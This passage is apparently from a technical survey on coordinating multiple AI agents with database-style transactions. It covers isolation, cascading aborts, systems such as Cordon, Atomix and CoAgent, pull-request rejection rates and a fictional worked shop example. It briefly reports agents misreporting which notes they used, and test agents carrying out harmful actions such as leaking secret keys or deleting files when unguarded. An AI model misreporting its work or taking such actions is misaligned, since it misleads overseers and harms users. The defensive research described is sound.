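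A speed-up of 1.23 times means about 19% less time, so the repaired plan kept nearly half of the faulty plan's time saving. But the planner needed a failed run to find the dependencies. For a task that a team performs only once, that run would probably take more time than the repaired plan saves. The result comes from a single task with a plan written by a person, so it shows that safe parallel work can be faster, but not how much faster it usually is.

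### Unknown and unrecorded reads

A system can order conflicting tasks in advance only if it knows what they will read and write. Brook-2PL, for example, analyses database programs before they run. An agent, however, decides what to read as it works, and Lyu and colleagues note that agents often search entire repositories to orient themselves. Writes can also be hard to predict, because a command may change more than the items it names.

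*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a planner that collects a declaration of each task's files in advance. It runs tasks in parallel only if the files they will write don't overlap, and it merges each task's work before the work of any task that depends on it. This prevents conflicts over the same files if the declarations are accurate and the dependencies don't form a loop. The shared test file in Task 4 shows how easily a declaration can be wrong.

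Recording reads as they happen is more reliable, but a log of requests can miss much of what an agent uses. Khan ran four GPT-4o-mini agents on coding tasks in ten areas and counted 128,622 references to shared notes. In 73.9% of them, the agent had not requested the note in that step. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across areas.

The server may still have had a record of those notes, because an agent might fetch a note in step 5 and use it again from memory in step 12. A log of the whole session covered 99.8% of the notes that agents said they had used. However, agents often claimed to have used notes that they had not. A language model judged this to be so in 32% of cases, and a person in 49%. Khan therefore puts the coverage of genuine reads below 70%. To decide whom an abort affects, a system needs the log of the whole session, and even that misses information that reaches the agent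 by another route.

### Running the work again

When a database aborts a transaction, it can usually run the same program again. A language model may produce a different solution each time, even from the same inputs. Mozafari points out that this variation is separate from isolation. Serializability restricts the order of reads and writes but doesn't require a transaction to produce the same result twice, so the rules about schedules still apply to agents.

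However, the unpredictability makes recovery harder. Mraz and colleagues suggest logging every model output and tool response, so that after a crash an agent can return to where it was. That doesn't help an agent that has to abort because it read a value the system later undid, since replaying the log would repeat the decisions based on that value. The agent has to reason again from the point where it read the value, and it may then change different files than it did the first time.

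Agents also make it harder to judge whether a compensation is sound, meaning that the other transactions end in a state they could have reached without the cancelled one. If those transactions are agents, there may be many such states, and nobody can find them all by running the agents again. A practical test would have to check specific requirements, such as whether the code works, instead of comparing the result with one correct state.

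### A context that keeps what it read

A database program that restarts after an abort loses its temporary values, but an agent's context normally only grows. Lyu and colleagues explain that a value an agent has read stays in its context, and the agent keeps relying on it until it is told otherwise.

Suppose an agent reads a port number, 8081, from a file that another agent has changed, and the system then rolls the file back to 8080. The agent that read the file still has 8081 in its context and may write it into a new file an hour later. Neither restoring the first file nor undoing everything the agent has written so far prevents this.

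To abort the reader completely, the system has to discard the reader's context or restore a copy saved before the read. Both options remove the useful work done since the read. The system could instead add a message that the port is 8080 again, but the context would then contain both port numbers, and the model would have to identify which of its earlier conclusions depended on the wrong one.

An agent can have the same problem when its own change fails. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that records "order placed" in its memory before the database has confirmed the order. The database then aborts the transaction, so no order exists, but the agent continues as if it did and may tell other agents that the order was placed.

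## Agent systems that hide, order or repair changes

Once an agent has used a value that someone later withdraws, that value is hard to remove from the agent's work. The simplest protection is to hide unfinished changes from other agents and people. Where that is impossible, a system can control the order in which changes become final, or tell agents what has changed and let them repair their own work. Research systems from 2026 adapt all three ideas from databases. They differ mainly in the information they need about an agent's tools and in how much they rely on the agent's judgment.

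### A separate copy for each agent

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, in which a manager agent divides a programming task among several engineer agents. Each engineer works in a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the code with its own branch, and tests its work before submitting it. The manager then merges the work into the main branch. If a conflict makes the merge fail, the engineer fetches the current main branch, resolves the conflict in its own copy and submits again. Yang and colleagues class this as optimistic isolation, because the agents work freely and conflicts are found only at the merge.

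The manager also keeps a graph of which parts of the program depend on which, and assigns a part only when everything it needs is already in the main branch. If the merge counts as the commit, this is the cascadeless rule applied to whole tasks, because no engineer builds on work that another might still discard. Like a transaction under that rule, an engineer whose next part depends on unfinished work has to wait. But a merge is final only within the team. The manager reviews the whole product at the end, and by then other parts may depend on one that turns out to be faulty.

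Geng and Neubig ran the comparison of separate and shared copies that Yang and colleagues cite. In the shared version, all the engineers worked in one copy, and the manager told them to keep to their own files. The scores are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Benchmark | One agent | Several agents, shared copy | Several agents, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers in code) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
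| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Separate copies added 7.8 points on PaperBench but only 3.0 on Commit0-Lite. On Commit0-Lite, the manager starts with a skeleton of the library and its tests, so it can keep the engineers' work separate fairly well through instructions alone. On PaperBench, it has to work out the program's structure from a research paper, and its instructions are less reliable.

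Despite the gain, CAID was slower and more expensive than a single agent. With two engineers on PaperBench, it took 15% longer and cost twice as much. With four on Commit0-Lite, it took 2.3 times as long and cost four times as much. The engineers work in parallel, but merging and testing happen one at a time. Using eight engineers instead of four lowered the score. A good division of work matters more than the number of agents. In two runs on the same library, the finished code passed 34.3% and 8.7% of the tests, and in the worse run the manager never assigned a file that much of the rest depended on.

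Geng and Neubig also tested the effect of review before each merge on eight of the libraries. When the manager reviewed every engineer's code, 60.2% of the tests passed, compared with 55.1% when the engineers checked their own. The manager's review made the runs 64% longer, even though the manager was another agent rather than a person.

### Holding back files and messages together

A branch doesn't hold back the e-mails an agent sends while it works. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to everything an agent does during a task. The system intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It puts changes to local files in a layer over the real workspace that only the agent can read, and holds messages, network requests and other outward actions in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and a policy.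 If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the workspace and releases the approved actions. Otherwise, it discards both.

Cordon combines deferred update with Gray's list of real actions that wait for the commit. It also records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones, so it can judge the steps together. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal the key.

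Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that each led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 harmful actions. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Since the same team designed the tasks and the system, this is weak evidence that Cordon would stop harms nobody anticipated. On ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

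A separate test compared ways of undoing a failed step. Cordon's rollback took about 4 milliseconds and left no trace of the step, and the work could resume in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences because it ignores untracked files, and the work could not resume in any trial. A team that relies on Git to abort an agent's work therefore also has to remove the untracked files the agent created.

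Cordon rules out cascading aborts for the changes it holds back, because nobody outside the task can read those changes before the task commits. This works only if every change passes through Cordon and each tool declares what it affects. If a tool doesn't meet these conditions, Cordon either blocks it or records that its effects can't be undone.

### Atomix: waiting for earlier work to end

Some changes cannot be held back. An agent repairing a live server cluster has no private copy to work on, and it must see the effect of each repair before choosing its next step. Lyu and colleagues point out that production databases and other companies' services present the same difficulty.

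Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, let such changes take effect immediately but control when they become final. Their system, Atomix, works like this:

1. Each tool call gets a number from a counter that only goes up. A transaction's number is the highest among its calls.
2. An adapter, a small program around each tool, records what the transaction reads and changes.
3. When all the calls have finished, the harness seals the transaction, which fixes its footprint. If a tool later adds another read or change, Atomix aborts the transaction.
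4. The sealed transaction waits until no earlier work can still arrive on anything in its footprint.
5. Atomix checks whether another transaction has committed a change to something this one read. If so, it aborts the transaction and retries it. If not, it commits.

For step 4, Atomix keeps a frontier for each resource, such as a file or a booking. The harness may move the frontier of resource r up to a number e only after every transaction with a lower number that touched r has committed or aborted. A transaction T with the number e(T) can commit when

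`frontier(r) ≥ e(T)` for every resource r in its footprint.

Suppose T5 and T7 both use the same hotel booking, while T6 uses a different one. T7 finishes first but must wait, because T5 might still change the booking. T6 shares nothing with T5 and can commit immediately. Once T5 has ended, the harness moves the booking's frontier to 7. If T5 changed something T7 had read, T7 starts again; otherwise, T7 commits. Without sealing, T7 could pass this test and then touch another resource on which earlier work was still open.

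The wait resembles a commit dependency, except that T7 waits for T5 whether or not it has read anything T5 wrote. What happens if T7 has read such a value and T5 aborts depends on the check in step 5. In the published algorithm, each resource has a version number that goes up only when a transaction commits a change. Suppose T5 changes the booking, T7 reads the change, and T5 then aborts and reverses it:

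`w5[x] r7[x] a5 c7`

The version number is the same as when T7 read the booking, so the check passes and T7 commits with a value that T5's abort removed. Mohammadi and colleagues write that Atomix prevents dirty reads between the transactions it manages. That would hold in this case only if Atomix also counted a reversal as a change.

#### Three ways to treat an action

Atomix treats an action according to whether anyone can reverse it and whether it can wait.

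| Treatment | Example | When the tool runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run now and compensate | reserving a hotel room | immediately | Atomix runs a prepared reversal, such as a cancellation |
| Buffer | writing a local file | at the commit | Atomix discards the action |
| Hold until commit | sending an e-mail | at the commit | Atomix discards the action |

The last two work in much the same way. Atomix replies that it has stored or queued the action, and the agent continues, assuming the action will succeed. They differ in what is at stake, because nobody can take back an e-mail sent too early.

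Outsiders can see actions in the first group before the commit. The hotel has the reservation as soon as the agent makes it and may turn away another guest, and a later cancellation won't bring that guest back. In the textbook's terms, the hotel has made a dirty read that Atomix can neither delay nor undo. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation so that Atomix can work with unmodified services.

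#### What the tests found

The main test of recovery used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an online shop. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing and counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicate or half-reversed actions. Atomix had clean successes in 57% of the 30 tasks. Six alternatives, including sagas and a method that checks for changes and retries, had clean success rates between 0% and 7%.

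The seventh, checkpoint replay, restores the agent's saved state after a failure and reruns the agent from there. It reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. The two tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs with a 10% failure rate. So for recovery from failed calls alone, these results are no reason to prefer Atomix to the simpler method.

The methods differed in the e-mail test. In 500 trials the transaction aborted, so the e-mail should not have been sent. Atomix sent none of these e-mails, checkpoint replay sent 200 and sagas sent 400. Two other methods also sent none, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the e-mail tool. In another 500 trials the e-mail was valid, and every method sent it every time. Atomix's result also depends on how each tool is labelled. When the researchers mislabelled the e-mail tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid e-mails.

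In a third test, four agents tried to cancel or change the same orders. Atomix produced no conflicting results in 100 runs. Locking each order for the whole task also prevented conflicts but made agents wait, while locking it only during a single call allowed almost five conflicts per run.

None of these tests includes a person who takes a day to approve the work. If the approval were part of the transaction, the frontier of every resource the agent had touched would not advance during that day, and all later work on those resources would have to wait. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend smaller transactions, each covering one phase of an agent's work. The whole task is then a saga, so a reviewer may reject phases that have already committed.

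### CoAgent: telling the reader what changed

CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, lets agents read and write without waiting. Its main test case is the trial copy of the geo service described earlier, which agent B built from a faulty image just before agent A repaired the original. B read stale data, so there was no cascade to prevent, but its work still needed correcting.

CoAgent gives each agent a fixed place in an order before it starts. The result should be what the agents would have produced one after another in that order. Suppose A comes first:

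- **Reads:** an agent gets the value it would have found at its place in the order, as far as the system can determine this. If B has already changed something that A now reads, A gets the earlier version.
- **Notifications:** if A changes something that B has read, CoAgent adds a message with the new value to B's context. B decides whether the change matters and repairs whatever depended on the old value.
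- **Writes:** these take effect immediately. If A writes to an item after B has, CoAgent can undo B's write, apply A's and then put B's back on top.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because agents that notify each other could keep making corrections without end. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. If they start together, both write 4. If each then learned of the other's change, both would write 2, then 1, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and stops, and the second corrects y from 4 to 2.

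CoAgent can undo a write only if someone has prepared an inverse in advance, much like a compensation in a saga. Each tool therefore has one part that saves whatever a reversal would need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, must first save the database's contents. CoAgent holds any action that has no inverse, such as a payment, until every earlier agent has committed.

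Agents usually work with free-form commands, which have no declared footprint and no inverse. CoAgent replaces these with registered tools, and a second agent, which can read the cluster but not change it, builds new ones on request. Over 71 server-repair tasks, the second agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and it found a working inverse for each. An agent using these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent using free-form commands.

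#### The trial copy under five methods

Lyu and colleagues ran the case of the trial copy under five methods:

| Method | Time | Image in the trial copy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | correct | nothing overlapped |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | faulty | B kept the old image |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | correct | the agents deadlocked, and B had to start again |
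| Abort and retry | 63.7 s | correct | B finished, failed the final check and discarded 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | correct | B replaced the image with a single command |

Under CoAgent, A's repair of geo triggered a notification after 15.7 seconds. B read the image again and found that this setting was out of date but the rest of the trial copy, including its label and network route, was still valid. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change.

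The other experiments had similar results. Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from an office-work benchmark and a server-operations benchmark, and wrote a conflicting second task for each. They ran every pair ten times under each method. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended correctly. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of serial work and was 1.4 times as fast, but spent 15% more on tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as serial work and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. Abort-and-retry ran at 0.93 times the speed of serial work and used 1.83 times the tokens, because agents kept discarding finished work.

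These pairs are close to the worst case for the older methods, since the researchers chose them to conflict. If conflicts were rare, abort-and-retry would waste much less. The tasks were also short and involved only two agents at a time, so the experiments don't show how CoAgent would perform with dozens of agents working for hours.

They also don't cover an agent whose work someone rejects. CoAgent's correctness proof assumes that every agent succeeds when it runs alone. If a reviewer rejected A's repair, CoAgent could restore the old image with the registered inverse and, if B was still running, notify B in the usual way. If B had already committed, the team would face the dilemma that recoverable schedules are meant to prevent.

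### Can an agent's judgment replace a forced abort?

A database aborts T2 because it has to assume that T2 used everything it read. For an agent, this assumption is very wasteful. If an agent searches a whole repository and a colleague then adds a line to a log file, a strict rule would discard hours of the agent's work even though none of it depended on that file.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, a different group from the one behind CoAgent, make the case for selective revalidation, which means checking only the facts that justify an action. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a faulty item. The limit is £100, and the refund is waiting for approval. Several things might change in the meantime:

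| Change | Effect on the refund | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | none | update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | still allowed | continue |
| The item turns out not to be faulty | no longer justified | plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | no longer allowed | block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | would be a duplicate | block the refund |

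A system that only compares version numbers would treat all five changes alike. The group's prototype, ATR, instead keeps a list of conditions for each action, such as "the amount is within the limit", and tests those that a change might affect. Developers write the conditions as program code, so testing them doesn't require a model. In 210,000 runs, ATR never allowed an invalid action or blocked a valid one. A rule that started again after every change discarded 84,000 plans that were still good.

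The 210,000 runs repeat only 15 different cases, and the rules that ATR applied also defined the right answers. The runs show that the program works as intended, but not that developers can list every condition that matters. When the researchers deleted the record of a critical dependency in 10% of unsafe cases, ATR allowed about 10% of the unsafe actions, with no warning that a condition was missing.

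A condition can also become false between the check and the action. In one test, the refund limit changed during that gap. The shop's database checked only that the order was unchanged, and it accepted all 100 invalid refunds. When it also checked the version of the refund policy, it rejected all 100. ATR can therefore guarantee only the conditions that the database or service checks when it carries out the action.

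Mozafari avoids the question for changes to an agent's instructions, policies, models and tools. His prototype, SemIso, can record the version of each that a task first uses and keep supplying that version after pauses and to any sub-agents. It also blocks merging the results of two branches that relied on incompatible versions. This is close to snapshot isolation and has the same drawback, because the task may finish under a policy that is no longer in force. Users can choose a setting that gives priority to new versions that are compatible with the rest. SemIso does not hold back an agent's actions or coordinate its changes to shared data, so it can't prevent a cascade.

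CoAgent leaves the decision to the model, so nobody needs to foresee every condition. B could tell that only the image was out of date, although no developer had written a rule about trial copies. But in five of the 100 runs, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that it did not affect its task. The agents used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. Longer tasks, however, would give an agent more chances to be wrong. If an agent had a 5% chance of misjudging each of 20 important changes, and the errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake 64% of the time.

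The more basic objection is that a single misjudgment can break CoAgent's guarantee of serializability, because its proof assumes that agents repair their work correctly when notified. Locking and forced aborts keep a schedule serializable however badly the programs reason. When CoAgent's guarantee breaks, nothing in the system reveals it, and both agents report success, as they did when the trial copy received the faulty image.

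An action can pass a correct recheck even if the agent would now choose a different one. He and Yu distinguish two standards. The strict one requires everything the agent relied on to be unchanged at the commit, while the weaker one only requires the action to pass a new check against current information. Suppose the limit was £50 when the agent considered the £80 refund, so it proposed £50. If the limit then rises to £100, the £50 refund still meets every condition, but an agent that started now would offer £80.

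An agent's judgment can reasonably replace an abort when a mistake is easy to correct and something other than the agent is likely to find it. For the trial copy, a simple test could compare its image with that of the live service before the release. An agent that is unsure whether a change matters should redo the affected part, because an unnecessary redo only repeats some work, while wrongly ignoring the change leaves a faulty result for others to build on. For a payment or an e-mail, a test afterwards comes too late, so the system should hold the action until the information behind it is final, or at least check explicit conditions when it releases the action.

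## A worked case: an agent's change used before it is reviewed

Others who use an agent's change before it is reviewed save time, but they lose the work they built on it if the reviewer rejects it. Whether the time saved outweighs the work lost depends on how often reviewers reject such changes, how long reviews take and how much others build on a change in the meantime.

### A day at an online shop

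This example, including its times and prices, is fictional. Agent A works on an online shop's code. Other parts of the code call the delivery interface to get a delivery price, and A changes the interface to return an expected delivery date as well. A also edits a settings file. It finishes at 9:00, and a reviewer will look at the change at 15:00.

| Time | What happens | Reads from |
|---|---|---|
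| 9:00 | Agent A saves the new interface, x, and the settings file, s | none |
| 10:00 | Agent B starts a checkout page that shows the date, and finishes it at 12:00 | A |
| 11:00 | C, who works in customer service, sees a date in a preview of the shop and e-mails a customer that a parcel will arrive on Friday | A |
| 12:00 | Agent D starts an order-tracking page based on B's page, and finishes it at 14:00 | B |
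| 13:00 | Agent E, which has spent an hour writing a new settings file, saves it over A's version without reading that version | none |
| 15:00 | The reviewer rejects A's change because the dates ignore public holidays | |

The shop can use the two new pages only together. The changes by B, D and E need to pass automatic tests but don't need a review. With y for B's page, z for D's page and m for C's e-mail, the schedule is:

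`wA[x] wA[s] rB[x] rC[x] wC[m] wB[y] rD[y] wE[s] wD[z] aA`

The search for affected readers starts with A. B and C read from A, and D read from B, although D never opened a file that A had changed. The customer read C's e-mail. E read nothing from A, so its settings file can stay.

If the team used only Git's branch records, it would find B and D but miss C, the only reader who has told a customer something false.

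### The same day under five rules

With no control, B and D merge their pages as soon as they finish, and both go live at 14:00. At 15:00, the reviewer restores the copies of A's files saved before 9:00. The checkout page then stops working because it requests a date that the interface no longer returns. Restoring the settings file also erases E's version.

Under the recoverable rule, B and D start just as early, but the system delays their merges until A's change is approved or rejected. After the rejection, it discards both pages. B starts again on the old interface at 15:00 and D follows at 17:00, so the pages go live at 19:00. The rule doesn't stop C's e-mail, because C isn't a transaction. E still loses an hour's work.

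Under the cascadeless rule, B can't use the new interface before 15:00, C can't see the preview, and D can't start until B finishes at 17:00. The pages go live at 19:00, as before, but nobody has built anything on A's change. E can still overwrite A's settings file, so restoring the old copy erases E's work here too. The strict rule prevents this by making E wait until 15:00.

With compensation, the pages go live at 14:00 and stay up. After the rejection, an agent spends an hour on a new version of the interface that keeps the date field but leaves it empty. E's file stays as it is, and C sends the customer a correction. This works because a missing date does little harm, but it would not work if A's change had shown customers each other's addresses.

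| Rule | Hours waited before starting | Hours finished work was on hold | Hours of others' work discarded | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 1 | broken checkout page, false promise to a customer |
| Recoverable | 0 | 4 | 5 | false promise to a customer |
| Cascadeless | 14 | 0 | 1 | none beyond E's lost work |
| Strict | 16 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Compensation | 0 | 0 | 0 | a promise that C has to correct, wrong dates until the repair, an unused field in the code |

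The strict rule need not waste the 16 hours of waiting, because an agent that has to wait can work on something else. Its main drawback is a later launch, which happens only if the reviewer approves A's change. The pages would then go live at 19:00 under the strict and cascadeless rules, instead of 15:00 under the recoverable rule. If the reviewer rejects the change, they go live at 19:00 under all three.

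B could also have built its page on the last approved version of the interface, without dates. This satisfies the cascadeless rule without waiting, and B's page would already have been correct after the rejection. If the reviewer had approved the change, B and D would have had to add the dates later. This is a good option only when the work is useful without the new feature.

### When early use pays

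Letting others use a change before its review pays if the chance of rejection, multiplied by the cost of discarded work and clean-up, is below the average value of the waiting avoided. In the shop, early use saves time only if the reviewer approves the change, so with p for the chance of rejection the condition is:

`p × (discarded work + clean-up) < (1 − p) × value of the time saved`

The earlier rule for when a transaction should read an uncommitted value is a special case in which both sides of the comparison are measured in hours and there is nothing to clean up.

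Suppose that an hour's delay in launching the pages costs the shop $20 and an hour of an agent's work costs $10. If the reviewer approves the change, early use by B and D launches the pages four hours sooner than waiting would, which saves $80. If the reviewer rejects it, early use wastes four hours of agents' work, worth $40. Early use therefore saves money on average as long as p, the probability of rejection, is below 80/(80 + 40), or about 67%.

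For the e-mail, suppose that answering the customer four hours earlier is worth $20 and that correcting a false promise costs $200 in staff time and credit. C should then send the e-mail before the review only if p is below 20/(20 + 200), or 9%. The team should decide separately for each reader, because a single decision for B, C and D together would set the limit at 29%, and C would then send the e-mail too early whenever p was between 9% and 29%.

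*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) is stricter about such messages. It proposes a cost-based rule for letting agents proceed before a decision, but excludes sending e-mails and charging cards whatever the expected gain, because its formula counts only wasted computing. Putting a price on a false promise, as in the shop, is more flexible, but the result depends on how accurate the price is. A ban is safer where nobody can estimate the harm.

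*Sherlock* (2025) describes a system in which early use is an easier choice. While a checker examines one step of an agent's work, the system already runs the steps that depend on it. If the check fails, the system discards the results of those dependent steps and reruns them with the corrected output. This saves time because the checker's corrections often leave the meaning of the output unchanged.

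### How often reviewers reject agents' work

Developers usually submit an agent's work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a branch into the main code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in popular public projects, from a collection that runs to mid-2025. Maintainers merged 71.5% and closed 21.6% without merging, so they rejected 23% of those they had decided on. The rest were still open. The share merged ranged from 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex to 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot.

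Newer figures are lower, but they describe a different kind of decision. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code between late 2025 and October 2026. In the groups compared, developers closed only 4% to 7% of their pull requests without merging. But in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own 95% of the time, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. These rates therefore show how often people discard work they supervised themselves, not how often an independent reviewer, like the one in the shop, would have rejected it.

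Independent review may be common where agents submit work from their own accounts. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests from people.

The time to a decision varies even more than the rejection rate. The table also shows how often developers reversed a change after merging it.

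| Source | Rejected or not merged | Time taken | Reversed after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachuma and Zibran, five agents in public projects | 23% of decided requests | median under 1 hour for Codex, 9 for Devin, 13 for Copilot | not measured |
| Hua, users of Claude Code | 4% to 7% | median under half an hour | 0.3% within 30 days |
| Kraishan, the same public projects as in the first row | not compared | median of 1 to 4 hours to the first human review, 12.6 for Claude Code | 6.1% to 14.5% within 90 days |
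| He and colleagues, one software company | rose from 9% to 15% | slowest tenth of closely reviewed changes took about 73 hours or more | no increase |

The two reversal figures differ widely partly because the researchers counted differently. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted any reversal that touched the file a pull request had changed most, which can include reversals of other people's changes. By the same measure, developers reversed 11.5% of human pull requests. Hua counted only reversals whose title referred to the original pull request, which misses changes that someone quietly rewrote. The true rate probably lies between the two. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that engineers at Google reversed AI-generated changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones, so approved AI work does not seem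 unusually likely to be reversed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, and each reviewer handled twice as many as before. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size.

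A high rejection rate for agents' changes can have causes other than bad code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 pull requests by hand and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of the rejected ones. Workflow constraints explained 31.2%, and the rest had no visible reason. B and D lose their work whatever the reason for rejecting A's change, so better coding models would remove only part of the risk.

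At a rejection rate of 23%, B and D should use A's change early and C should hold the e-mail. This gains the shop $52 on average compared with making everyone wait, while letting all three go ahead gains only $22. Other teams should use their own records, because *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) finds that rejection rates differ between repositories and attributes about two-fifths of the variation in decision times to differences between repositories.

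### Rollbacks by agents and by databases

A rejection rate of 23% is about five times the highest abort rate in the database benchmarks described earlier, 4.5%. If B's and D's changes also needed review, and each independently had the same chance of rejection, reviewers would accept all three only 45% of the time. The rates for Claude Code users are close to those of databases, but even half an hour is a very long time for a database transaction to stay open.

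Agents also roll back much of their own work before anyone else sees it. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from Neon, a database service that lets users create branches of a whole database. Agents created 20 times as many branches as people and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, or 2.5 times as many rollbacks per branch. The paper gives no totals, so p can't be calculated from these ratios.

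Many of these rollbacks are also deliberate. An agent may try ten solutions on ten branches, keep one, and discard the other 90%. That is above the 67% limit in the shop, so nobody else should build on such a branch before the agent has chosen. If nobody does, the rollbacks cause no cascade, and the main requirement is that the database can create and discard branches with little overhead.

### Why the delay before a decision matters most

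Suppose that every item that depends on A's change, as well as the change itself, gains new dependents at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. If others can use each new item immediately, the expected number of items after t hours, including A's change, is:

`e^(0.5t)`

This is the formula for compound growth, because new items gain dependents of their own. It gives 1.6 items after one hour and 20 after six.

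Agents need time to produce something that others can use. B took two hours, so the table also shows the result if each new item takes two hours before anyone can build on it. The hours at risk are the hours dependents have worked by the time of the decision, assuming they keep working until then.

| Delay before the decision | Items, if usable immediately | Items, if usable after two hours | Hours at risk, if usable immediately | Hours at risk, if usable after two hours |
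|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 hour | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 3 hours | 4.5 | 2.6 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 6 hours | 20 | 6.2 | 32 | 12 |

Halving the chance of rejection halves the expected loss. Halving the delay from six hours to three cuts the hours at risk to an eighth in the faster model and about a fifth in the slower one. Even if nobody built on the dependents' work, the shorter delay would still cut those hours to a quarter, because there would be half as many dependents and each would have worked half as long.

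A long delay before review can leave more work to undo if other agents have built on A's change and it is rejected, but it also means a longer wait for those agents if they can't use the change until it is reviewed. A long delay therefore doesn't necessarily favor waiting, and reviewing the change sooner usually helps more than choosing a better rule for when agents may use it.

The growth formula fails over longer periods. After 13 hours, the median decision time for Copilot, it gives 665 items, which is more than the number of agents or files most teams have. Growth slows once everyone who might use the change already does, and many changes have no dependents. The rate of 0.5 an hour is also an assumption. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu and Karthik, 2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. This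 figure measures how often agents could build on each other's pending work, not how often they do.

A few slow reviews can also account for most of the dependents, even when the median decision time is short. Codex's pull requests had a median decision time of under an hour but a mean of 19.4 hours, because a few took very long. Suppose a team decides 90% of changes in half an hour and the other 10% in six hours. Under the faster model, the slow 10% account for 88% of all dependents. Such a team should pay more attention to its slowest reviews than to its typical ones.

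### Applying this to the shop

These results suggest four precautions, each of which would have changed what happened at the shop that day: making changes smaller and deciding on them earlier, merging a change only after whatever it builds on has been approved, recording who has read what, and sending outside messages last.

A could have split its work into two parts. The first adds an empty date field to the interface and edits the settings file, and the second calculates the dates. If the reviewer approves the first part at 9:30, B and D can build on an approved interface and launch their pages at 14:00. At 15:00, the reviewer rejects only the calculation, so B and D lose nothing. E's file is also safe, because it replaced an approved version that nobody needs to restore.

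Some evidence suggests that smaller changes also do better in review. Nachuma and Zibran found that maintainers were less likely to merge larger changes, even after allowing for differences between agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports the same pattern in the same collection of pull requests. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging agents' pull requests and found conflicts in 27.67% of them, more often in larger ones. But large changes may fail because the tasks behind them are harder, and splitting those tasks would not remove the difficulty.

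Two small reviews also interrupt the reviewer twice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21% as the volume grew. If deciding earlier also makes reviews more superficial, the reviewer may approve a faulty change and have to reverse it after others have merged work based on it. Reviewing changes in a different order would help without taking extra reviewing time. For example, a shared interface that two agents are waiting to use should come before a change that nobody needs until tomorrow.

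If the reviewer can't review any of A's work before 15:00, the team can still delay merging B's and D's pages. If the reviewer then approves A's change, the delay postpones the launch by one hour and costs $20. If the reviewer rejects it, the delay prevents a broken checkout page. At a rejection rate of 23%, the delay is worthwhile if a broken page would cost the shop more than about $67. The systems described in the previous section can enforce such a rule, and a small team could apply it with a note on each pull request.

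Recording reads makes the clean-up complete, though it doesn't prevent any loss. Mraz and colleagues propose giving each task an identifier and sending it with every tool call. The program that hands out the tasks could then abort only A's writes and the tasks that read them, leaving E alone. The clean-up could include C only if the preview required a login and kept a list of visitors. With that list, the team could have told C at 15:00 that the date was wrong.

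Holding C's e-mail until the review would have been better. The customer would have waited four hours but received no false promise. If the customer needed an answer at 11:00, C could have replied using the approved version of the shop, which gave no delivery date.

None of this helps if the reviewer approves A's change at 9:30 and finds a serious fault in it a week later. By then B and D have merged their pages, C has sent the e-mail, and the team can only compensate.
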